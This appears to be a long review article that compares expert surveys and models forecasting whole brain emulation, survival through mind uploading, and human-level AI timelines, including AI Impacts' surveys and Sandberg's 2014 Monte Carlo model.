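People who preserve brains, or study how to, have considered emulation much more directly. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of this group between April and June 2025 for *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. ("Biostasis" is the field's name for preserving people in the hope of reviving them.) They invited 46 people, found through their own contacts and the speaker list of a biostasis conference, and got 22 replies. Most respondents did research, and 59 per cent had spent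 ten years or more in the field.

The survey compared three ways of reviving a preserved person. In conventional cell repair, tiny robots would enter the body through its blood vessels and mend the cells in place. Molecular nanotechnology would take the body apart layer by layer, record where the molecules were, and rebuild it. The third was whole brain emulation. Respondents had to assume that preservation organisations survive and that technology advances as far as it ever will. The average probability they gave that a method would ever be technically able to revive people who were in storage by 2025 was 62 per cent for emulation, 53 per cent for nanotechnology and 23 per cent for cell repair.

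Fourteen of the 22 respondents (64 per cent) expected emulation to be available first, five chose cell repair and two chose nanotechnology. The published counts add up to 23, probably because the team counted one person's written comment as well as their choice.

The specialists were more cautious about reversible cryopreservation, which means cooling a whole body to storage temperature and later warming it back to lasting health. Researchers have done this with roundworms but never with a mammal. Eleven of 20 specialists gave at least even odds that someone would do it with a laboratory animal by the 2040s. Half were 90 per cent confident that it would happen by 2100, and the other half chose a later date or never. For a human patient, 15 of 19 gave even odds by the end of the century, but 14 of 20 would not be 90 per cent confident until after 2100, if ever.

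McKenzie and colleagues also asked respondents whether an emulation, done as well as possible, would revive them personally. Sixteen (73 per cent) thought or leaned towards thinking that it would, with their experience continuing. Five (23 per cent) thought or leaned towards thinking that it would not, and one was unsure. Respondents with no interest in preservation for themselves were told to answer as if they were someone they knew who had signed up, which probably raised the 73 per cent figure a little. The paper cites another survey, of people interested in cryonics, in which about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

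One specialist remarked that "identity is as identity does". A faithful emulation of someone who had looked forward to uploading would wake up pleased, and an emulation of someone who had dreaded it would wake up upset. If that is right, asking the emulation whether the person survived would not settle the question, because its answer would depend on what the person believed beforehand.

### What a survey of a committed field can show

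The team admits that its respondents are likely to be more hopeful than other scientists. People who think preservation is futile rarely work in the field, and several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that sell or provide it. With only 22 replies, one different answer moves a percentage by four or five points. The 62 per cent figure for emulation is therefore poor evidence of how likely it is.

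The specialists are more informative when their answers run against their own interests. They gave cell repair, which would return patients to their own bodies, less than a one in four chance of working. They listed poor preservation quality, even under ideal conditions, among the most likely reasons the effort would fail. Four of 21 said that no physical measurement of a preserved brain could convince them that it still held the person's memories.

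Their optimism also seems to come less from an unusual theory of memory than from what they expect future engineers will be able to do with the information stored in the brain. Of the 21 who gave a standard answer, 81 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of changes in neural connections and their strengths, compared with 70.5 per cent of the neuroscientists.

### Philosophers on survival

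PhilPapers, an online database of philosophical work, sent its 2020 survey to 7,685 philosophers, most of them at universities in English-speaking countries. About 23 per cent (1,785) completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists one question as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" This was one of sixty extra questions that each went to a random sixth of respondents. Other respondents could choose to answer it too, and about a thousand people answered it in total.

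Of these, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards "death" and 27.5 per cent towards "survival". The other 18.4 per cent gave another response, such as "undecided".

Letting people volunteer for a question seems to have made little difference, though it could have filled the sample with enthusiasts for uploading. If those who skipped the question or did not know the topic are counted, 51.7 per cent of the philosophers who received it at random chose death and 24.7 per cent chose survival, compared with 49.4 and 25 per cent of everyone who saw it. Weighting the random group to match the profession by gender and specialism changed its figures by less than a percentage point. The 77 per cent who never completed the survey could still differ in ways that nobody has measured.

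The survey also asked about an older puzzle, in which a teletransporter destroys your body, sends a description of it elsewhere and builds an exact replica there from new matter. Of the philosophers asked, 35.2 per cent said you would survive the trip and 40.1 per cent said you would not. Answers to this question and the one on mind uploading had a correlation of 0.65, one of the strongest between any two questions in the survey.

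Still, eight points fewer chose survival for uploading than for teletransportation, and fourteen points more chose death. In both cases the original brain is gone and only its pattern continues, so the most likely explanation is that some philosophers accept a replica made of flesh but reject one that runs on a computer. Other answers fit this explanation. In John Searle's "Chinese room", a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in that language by following English instructions for matching its symbols. The thought experiment is a standard argument that running a program is not enough for having a mind, and 67.1 per cent of respondents answered that the man "doesn't understand". Philosophers who thought that AI systems are or could be conscious were also more likely to choose survival (a correlation of 0.36).

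Choosing survival was less closely linked to theories of personal identity than one might expect. On the psychological view, which 43.7 per cent accepted or leaned towards, you continue to exist if your memories, beliefs and character carry on in the right way. The correlation between holding this view and choosing survival was also only 0.36, although the view seems compatible with surviving uploading. Some of its supporters presumably think that carrying on in the right way requires the same brain, and others may doubt that a computer would have any psychology to continue.

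No specialism favoured survival by a wide margin. Leaving aside "other" answers, 39.2 per cent of philosophers of mind, who know the subject best, chose survival, compared with 31.9 per cent of other respondents. The rest of both groups chose death. Decision theorists leaned slightly towards survival, while philosophers of religion and specialists in medieval and Renaissance philosophy leaned slightly towards death. Answers on uploading were not among those most strongly related to age, gender or nationality.

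The uploading question was new in 2020, so there is no trend, but philosophers were asked in both 2009 and 2020 whether a person survives a teletransporter. In comparable departments, 36.2 per cent chose survival in 2009 and 36 per cent in 2020. If views on uploading are as stable, they probably have not changed much since 2020.

No later poll appears to have put the survival question to philosophers. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) comes closest. It reports an early 2025 survey of 67 people, including 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents gave a median probability of 90 per cent that such minds are possible in principle. They thought brain simulations were the kind most likely to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to come from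 machine learning. Caviola and Saad warn that their recruitment probably favoured people who take the subject seriously. The result also concerns whether an upload would feel anything, and a philosopher can accept that it would while thinking it a different person from the original.

### Reasons for each answer

The argument that uploading is death starts from the fact that a scan produces information about a person, which can be used to make any number of copies. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, rather than a particular thing, like one printed copy of it. In that case, there could be as many instances of you as there are copies of a book. The leading theories of personal identity treat a person as a particular thing, so Goldwater thinks they rule uploading out. The case of Dave, still alive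 beside his digital copy, raises the same difficulty. Some philosophers also conclude that uploading is death because they think a computer would not be conscious, so nobody would survive.

The case for survival relies on gradual change. Chalmers, who helped to run the PhilPapers survey, imagines a man, Dave, who has one per cent of his brain replaced each month with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that Dave dies in any particular month. But if he survives each replacement, he must be the same person after the hundredth, when his brain is entirely artificial. Speeding the process up from years to minutes doesn't seem to kill him either. An opponent can say that Dave fades away by degrees, but then has to accept that he is, for a time, only partly himself. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, adds that uploading raises no harder problem of identity than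 body swaps, which philosophers have long discussed. Anyone who thinks a person could swap bodies would then need some other reason, such as doubts about computers, to reject uploading.

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of personality to a synthetic human ('mind uploading')*, question the common assumption that the continuation of identity is an objective matter, and argue that it is partly a social construction. On this view, whether a person survives uploading could depend on whether families, courts and the upload itself treat the upload as the same person. A survey of opinion would then be closer to evidence about survival itself, though there would be little reason to survey philosophers in particular.

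### Expecting emulation without expecting uploading

A philosopher who chose "death" can accept the neuroscientists' median date of 2125 for the first human emulation and still deny that anyone will survive uploading. The five preservation specialists who did not regard emulation as revival could take the same position, even if they expect emulation to be the first method to work.

This could explain some of the gap between the memory survey, in which about half expected a human emulation by 2125, and the Navarra survey, in which 22 per cent expected "mental uploading". If neuroscientists divide over survival as the philosophers did, and their views on survival are unrelated to whether they expect emulation, then 54 per cent of those who expect an emulation would answer "death". That leaves about 23 per cent of the whole group who expect an emulation and do not think the person would be dead.

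The match is probably partly luck. Philosophers who think machines can be conscious are more likely to choose survival, so neuroscientists who expect emulation may also be more likely to choose it than their colleagues. That would make the remaining share larger. Nobody has yet asked neuroscientists both questions.

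## Surveys on when machines will match human intelligence

Nobody has repeated a survey about emulation, so there is no way to tell whether the neuroscientists' median date of 2125 is changing. Surveys about human-level machine intelligence go back twenty years, and one research group has asked AI researchers almost the same questions four times. The answers show how quickly experts' predicted dates can change and how much they depend on the wording of the questions. Events have also shown whether the experts were right about a few milestones.

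### Early surveys

In 2005 the sociologist William Bainbridge published the dates by which 26 technology experts expected a long list of inventions. The experts had contributed to reports on the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Their median date for machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" was 2085. Few of them worked in AI, according to *Bainbridge Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, the research group whose own surveys are described below. Bainbridge's wording refers to a machine that does what brains in general do, and AI Impacts mentions no question about moving a person's mind into one. An expert could accept the 2085 date while thinking such a transfer impossible.

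Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg and Bostrom worked, surveyed 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence in 2011. The respondents' median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a larger survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and first published in 2016. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, an easier test than doing every task better than people. The median answers were around 2040 to 2050 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance.

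*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticised the sample. Only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the broad abilities of a person. They were predicting the arrival of a technology they had chosen to work on.

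The two groups disagreed sharply about emulation. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and respondents could pick several. Whole brain emulation was chosen by 46 per cent of the conference group and none of the most cited authors. The second group had only 29 respondents, so as many as one in ten of their peers could still have favoured emulation. Even so, it seems that enthusiasts for general intelligence took emulation seriously and most leading AI researchers did not.

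### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the group contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and that 352 replied. Later rounds followed in 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and the group published the last in September 2026. In every round, AI Impacts has defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

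Each round also included a question on when all *occupations* would be fully automatable. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50 per cent for each question. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the latest dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Asked in | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
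|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Each of these dates is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50 per cent, not the median of individual answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance within five years. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averages all the curves. They count an answer of "never" as a hundred million years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally gave a date of 2059,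 37 years away, which became 2060 after small corrections to the code and data.

The forecast date for machines doing all tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier over the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. AI Impacts widened its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, but this does not explain the jump, because people from the original two gave very similar answers to everyone else.

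The early end of the forecast changed much less. The 2022 respondents collectively gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2029, and the 2023 respondents moved that date to 2027. AI researchers already thought in 2022 that this might happen soon, and the biggest change was in how likely they thought a long wait was.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists Müller and Bostrom's midcentury result, then 2061, then 2047, and describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates. But the second date is later than the first, and the first two surveys do not form a trend because Müller and Bostrom asked an easier question of a more enthusiastic group. Another survey from late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), defined the goal as machines doing more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks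 better than the median paid worker. Its combined forecast was 2060. Its team also resurveyed some of AI Impacts' 2016 respondents, whose date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be significant. The move to earlier dates therefore seems to have begun only after 2022.

### Tasks, occupations and other wordings

The forecast date for machines that can do every occupation was later than the date for machines that can do every task by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. This seems inconsistent, since occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions and not from who received them.

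Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced different dates, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations follows others about when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants, AI researchers and workers in an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or estimated when machines would be adopted, despite instructions not to. The earlier questions about specific jobs seem a likely cause, because respondents who have just imagined a robot surgeon have a hard case in mind.

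The format of the question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years by which they think an event has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it happens within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, people given the first format estimated a 50 per cent chance that machines would outdo humans at every task within 17 years, while the estimates of people given the second format reached 50 per cent at 34 years. The published date gives both formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

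Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists about emulation using only the question format that produces earlier dates. If neuroscientists respond to the two formats as AI researchers do, the other format would have produced a date for human emulation well after 2125.

### Who answers

AI Impacts has done more than most survey teams to address nonresponse bias. According to its *FAQ*, in 2023 the group wrote to every researcher it could reach from the six venues, described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and offered payment after a trial showed that this raised the response rate. Of those it reached, 15 per cent took part. It also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than others to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level performance eleven years earlier than the others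 did. Their lower response rate made the combined date slightly too late.

The latest round also had a response rate of only 10 per cent, and AI Impacts thinks that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues it recruits from. These people know the newest systems best, but their careers and the value of their shares depend on rapid progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff. If that difference is typical, a sample with more company staff would probably have produced earlier dates, though not necessarily more accurate ones.

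### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

The answers from December 2024 were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. More recent surveys are smaller or ask something different.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, launched an expert panel in June 2025 and has surveyed it repeatedly since. Panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One question described possible states of AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually judge each closest to the truth. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23 per cent. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a probability and changed the wording after critics objected. The critics were right, because a panellist who was sure progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter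 of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25 per cent.

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years. In total, about two thirds thought AGI would exist by 2031, while 3.9 per cent thought it could never be built.

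This is a much lower bar than AI Impacts sets, because a system can match a well-trained person at many intellectual tasks without beating everyone at every task, including physical work. Some of the answers are also inconsistent, since about 23 people thought that AGI already existed but only 20 thought that current methods are sufficient to reach it.

Members of the public have sometimes given even earlier dates. In the 2023 AI, Morality and Sentience survey (AIMS) of US adults, the median respondent expected advanced AI within two to five years, depending on the kind. Few AI researchers would have agreed at the time. But the public sometimes expects slower progress than people who work in AI. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports on two polls from August 2026. In these, 39 per cent of 10,980 US adults expected AI to make a discovery worthy of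 a Nobel prize by 2030, compared with 91 per cent of 1,334 staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. By September the public figure had risen to 44 per cent.

The difference may arise partly because "advanced AI" means little to people who do not work on it, and a respondent who already talks to a chatbot could reasonably feel that it is nearly here. A Nobel-level discovery is easier to picture. Anthropic's staff are also trying to bring one about, so they are better informed than the public but less impartial.

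### Forecasts compared with events

Some of the advances forecast in AI Impacts' surveys have happened earlier than predicted. In the 2023 survey, respondents estimated when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could have a system doing the task within a year if it chose to. They expected solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics to come last, with a 50% chance of it being feasible within 27 years, or by around 2050. Their example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

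Three years later, in November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that dates from 1991. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had also been open for decades.

Respondents expected machines to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, the second-longest estimate for any task. The full task requires machines to do this routinely and to come up with the theorems themselves, so a few impressive proofs are not enough, but 2045 now looks far too late. Respondents expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, before either mathematical task. They had that order wrong, as well as the dates, unless a laboratory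 can already build a robot that does the wiring.

AI researchers also seem to have overestimated how hard their own kind of work is for machines, perhaps because they know its difficulties so well. When Grace and colleagues asked them which existing occupation would be among the last to be automated, the most common category of answer was "Computer and Mathematical", ahead of health care and management. By November 2026, AI models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who attempted the same coding and optimisation tasks in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, though doing well on these tasks does not mean that a model can replace a programmer.

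These cases may exaggerate how pessimistic the experts were. A forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 allows some chance of success by 2026, so one early success does not prove it wrong. People also notice a solved Millennium problem more than robots' continued inability to fold laundry, a task the same respondents expected robots to do within ten years. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the expected dates also moved later for 11 of the 32 tasks included in both, and earlier for the other 21.

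Short-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked predictions made about a year ahead. The forecasters were mainly early-career AI professionals who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and their median predictions for tests of AI research skills were mostly right. They followed the field closely and were predicting scores on existing tests, which is much easier than predicting when the Riemann hypothesis will be proved.

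METR measures the pace of progress more directly. Its report of 20 November 2026 uses a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 this was about an hour on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that rate continued, models would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours after a little more than six doublings, in the autumn of 2028. The rate may not continue, and even a year-long horizon on software tasks would leave out much of what AI Impacts means by "every task".

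In an earlier report, from 5 November, METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't judge how well supported the figure is. The report still changed minds, including that of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, with AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

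On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional figure of 65 per cent. He uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive things that people can typically do. His forecast is compatible with the 2042 date that AI researchers gave for a machine that beats every worker at every task. But those researchers answered before almost everything in METR's November reports had happened, and a survey today would probably produce an earlier date.

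### Digital minds and brain emulation

Caviola and Saad asked 67 people what kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience, which connects the dates for AI to emulation. The median probabilities that such a "digital mind" would exist were 4.5 per cent by 2025, 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. The median probability that one would ever exist was 73 per cent, well below the 90 per cent respondents gave for its being possible in principle. Many respondents thought a catastrophe might come first.

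The median probability given to machines matching human intelligence by 2040 was 50 per cent among specialists in AI research and policy, 35 per cent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among professional forecasters. Only seven forecasters took part, so their doubt may not be typical of the profession, but they were the only group whose job is making predictions.

The median probability that a brain simulation could in principle have experiences was 88 per cent, against 70 per cent for machine-learning systems such as language models. Respondents' estimates of what would come first were quite different:

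| First digital mind | Median probability | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning system | 50% | 47.1% |
| Brain simulation | 15% | 18.0% |
| Another kind, such as brain-inspired hardware | 10% | 12.2% |
| None will ever exist | 20% | 24.5% |

In the averaged responses, brain simulation accounts for slightly less than a quarter of the total probability that any digital mind will exist. This figure may be a little too low because *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) had respondents count only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. A conscious emulation of a mouse would probably not qualify, although the neuroscientists expected mice to be emulated long before people.

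In written comments, respondents who thought highly of brain simulation explained why they did not expect it to come first. Some pointed to large projects that had fallen short of their goals, including part of the European Human Brain Project, and expected money to go to AI with a commercial use instead. Others named brain scanning, computing power and hardware as obstacles. One view was that emulation could arrive before general AI only if governments agreed to halt work on AI based on machine learning. Users of the prediction platform Metaculus have also thought emulation unlikely to be the first route to human-level AI.

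Respondents also gave a median probability of 27.5 per cent that a digital mind would arrive before AGI. One commenter noted that before language models people had expected the reverse, and asked whether anyone had good reason to change their mind. The commenter suggested that AI had improved so gradually that people kept raising the standard for consciousness without noticing.

Estimated dates for conscious machines, like those for capable ones, vary with the question asked. Caviola and Saad cite another 2025 survey in which AI researchers and members of the US public both gave a median of 2050 as the year by which there was a 50% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist. That is more than twenty years later than the date AIMS respondents gave for advanced AI.

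### Whether the dates for emulation have moved

There is no series of surveys on emulation like the one on machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom asked about emulation as a contributor to machine intelligence, and Caviola and Saad asked about it as the first conscious machine, but neither pair asked for a date. The most cited AI authors in 2013 and the digital minds respondents in 2025 both gave emulation low ratings and did not see it as the likely route. However, they were answering different questions, and their ratings give little indication of whether emulation has become more or less likely to succeed eventually.

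The closest comparison comes from two separate surveys. Neuroscientists surveyed from August 2024 gave a median date of 2125 for a human emulation, while AI researchers surveyed that December gave 2042 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2098 for all occupations. The forecast for emulation is therefore 83 or 27 years later, depending on which AI date is used.

If AI researchers are right that machines will outperform humans at every task, including neuroscience, from 2042, and neuroscientists are right that emulation will arrive in 2125, machines will be better at brain research than any human for about eight decades before emulation is achieved. That could happen if research skill is not the main obstacle, since a team also has to slice and photograph a real brain, record from living ones, and pay for it all. But eighty years is a very long time for such research to fall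 short. More likely, most neuroscientists did not consider that machines might reach this level so early, or do not believe they will.

The early arrival of mathematical proofs does not show that emulation will also arrive early. Mathematics suits AI about as well as any science could, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it within hours. Emulation depends on physical work, as wiring a house does. Respondents to the digital minds survey suggested that AI could speed up emulation research. To find out whether neuroscientists agree, a survey would have to ask the same people when they expect machines to match human intelligence and when they expect an emulation. It would also have to ask when they would expect an emulation if machines could already do every task.

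## Forecasts from models, roadmaps and prediction platforms

Survey respondents can give a date without explaining it, but someone who forecasts with a model has to estimate each part of the problem separately. A reader who disagrees with one estimate can change it and see how the date changes. Sandberg built such a model of whole brain emulation in 2014. His median date of 2064 depends heavily on his expectations about computer prices.

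### How Sandberg's model works

Sandberg assumed that emulation has to wait for four things. Computers must be powerful enough to run a brain in sufficient detail, a project must be able to afford them, a machine must be able to scan a human brain in the same detail, and neuroscientists must know how to turn the scan into a working model. Nobody knows when any of these will happen, so he used a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that draws each unknown at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times. Each of his 100,000 runs had six steps:

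1. The program draws the level of detail that an emulation needs. Most draws land near a detailed model of each neuron's electrical behaviour, and some go as fine as individual proteins. The level determines the computing speed required, C.
2. It draws a computing budget, B, between a million and a billion dollars. Each tenfold range is equally likely, so a third of the runs have less than ten million.
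3. It draws a future for computer prices by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random selection of historical data. If M(t) is the speed that a dollar buys in year t, the hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C.
4. It picks a random year in the three decades after 2014 for serious work on scanning to begin. Success takes about ten years on average, with a standard deviation of ten.
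5. It draws the time that neuroscientists need to learn how to interpret the scans, counted from the same starting year. Sandberg considered this the hardest part to estimate and gave it a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. The arrival year is the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

Suppose that in one run work begins in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, neuroscience takes 28, and the hardware is ready in 2051. Emulation then arrives in 2058, when the neuroscience is finished. If the program had drawn a finer level of detail and the hardware had not been ready until 2075, emulation would have arrived in 2075.

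Among the runs in which emulation arrived, it did so by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. It arrived before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

The cause of the delay affects how much warning people would get. If researchers are only waiting for cheaper computers, they will already have emulated small animals, and people will see human emulation coming. If they are waiting for neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure, when computers are already cheap. In the most extreme runs, a million dollars would pay for billions of emulations as soon as the first one worked. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take those runs.

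### From a date to a probability

Sandberg assumes that emulation will arrive, so a reader who doubts this has to multiply Sandberg's probabilities by the chance that it is feasible. If that chance is, for illustration, 60 per cent, the probability of emulation is 30 per cent by 2064 (0.6 × 0.5) and 45 per cent by 2080, and it never exceeds 60 per cent.

Sandberg's 2064 median assumes that emulation is feasible in two ways. It assumes that computing power will grow enough, because he excluded the 20 per cent of his runs in which it levelled off too soon for emulation ever to arrive. It also assumes that a computer can reproduce a brain and that a scan can capture what matters. Someone whose "60 per cent" covers only this second assumption, and who accepts Sandberg's hardware results, would also need to multiply by 0.8, which gives a 24 per cent chance of emulation by 2064 (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5).

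The neuroscientists in the memory survey were much more cautious, with a median of 10 per cent confidence in a human emulation by 2075. Interpolating between Sandberg's dates gives about 67 per cent by 2075 if emulation is feasible, or 40 per cent after allowing for the 60 per cent chance that it is. Doubts about feasibility cannot explain the difference, and the neuroscientists mostly seem to expect the work to take longer. The chance that emulation is feasible would have to be only about 15 per cent to bring Sandberg's figure down to 10, but their median date for 50 per cent confidence was 2125, and they could have answered "Never".

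### Sandberg's assumptions

Sandberg warned that his predictions should be taken with "a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines "the author's own guesses". Running it 100,000 times shows precisely what those guesses imply but does not make them more accurate. His figure for neuroscience, for example, is not based on how long similar problems took, because he thought nobody could tell in advance which problems were similar.

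Some of the assumptions also affect how the model treats research funding. The budget covers only computers, and scanning costs nothing. Serious research always begins by 2044, so governments and investors never lose interest for half a century in any run. The 2064 date does not account for the possibility that public opposition could delay emulation.

Still, a model lets people test an assumption, which a survey median does not. Sandberg ran his with a second set of data on computer prices, and then with a curve that keeps rising at a steady rate and never levels off:

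| Computer prices | A quarter of arrivals by | Half by | Three quarters by | Runs in which emulation never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, S-shaped curve | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| Older data, S-shaped curve | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None, as the curve has no ceiling |

The older data give an earlier median but a more pessimistic forecast. With them, emulation arrives by 2059 in only about a quarter of all runs, compared with 40 per cent by 2064 in the main version. Assuming steady growth moves the median 51 years later, because the curve follows the long-run trend in computing and leaves out the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg wrote that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". That is hard to accept for the dates, since someone who agreed with him about everything except computer prices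 could end up within ten years of the neuroscientists' estimate of 2125.

### The inputs in 2025 and 2026

Computing now looks less likely to be the main obstacle than it did in 2014. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes a 2024 simulation by a team at Fudan University in China of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and took about ten hours to cover five minutes of brain time. Moving data between chips caused most of the delay. The model was very rough. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of the lead scientist's brain and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the connections a real one has. More realistic neurons would need far more computing power, so Sandberg's hardware condition has not been met, but Schons thinks the main problem is now a lack of biological data.

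Recordings of brain activity are especially poor. Researchers have recorded about 80 per cent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish at once, but at only about one frame per second, which is too slow to follow individual signals. The highest shares recorded in other species are about 50 per cent for the roundworm, 2 per cent for the mouse, 1 per cent for the fruit fly and practically none for humans. On present trends, Schons thinks whole-brain recording in mice may not come until late this century, if ever. Modellers of large brains would therefore have to infer activity from structure and molecules, the step that divided the neuroscientists in the memory survey.

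By late 2025, brain mapping had produced complete wiring diagrams of nine worms and two fruit flies. The first fly diagram, finished in October 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm, in the 1980s, to about $100 for a fly. A mouse neuron still costs more than $1,000 because it is larger and has many more branches for people to check.

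In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what a connectome of the whole mouse brain would take. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for five years. Human proofreading of the software's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could last 17 years. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that three advances since then could make it possible in about five years for $100 million. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its connections. E11 Bio, a non-profit, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes it easier to trace. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

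The $100 million claim is best read as a target, because PATHFINDER alone would not bring the cost down that far. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives roughly $90–260 million, and imaging would still cost $200–300 million, so reaching $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging. Later in the same essay, Schons puts a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", even if software does nearly all the proofreading. The McGovern Institute is also more cautious, estimating 10 to 15 years for a mouse wiring diagram.

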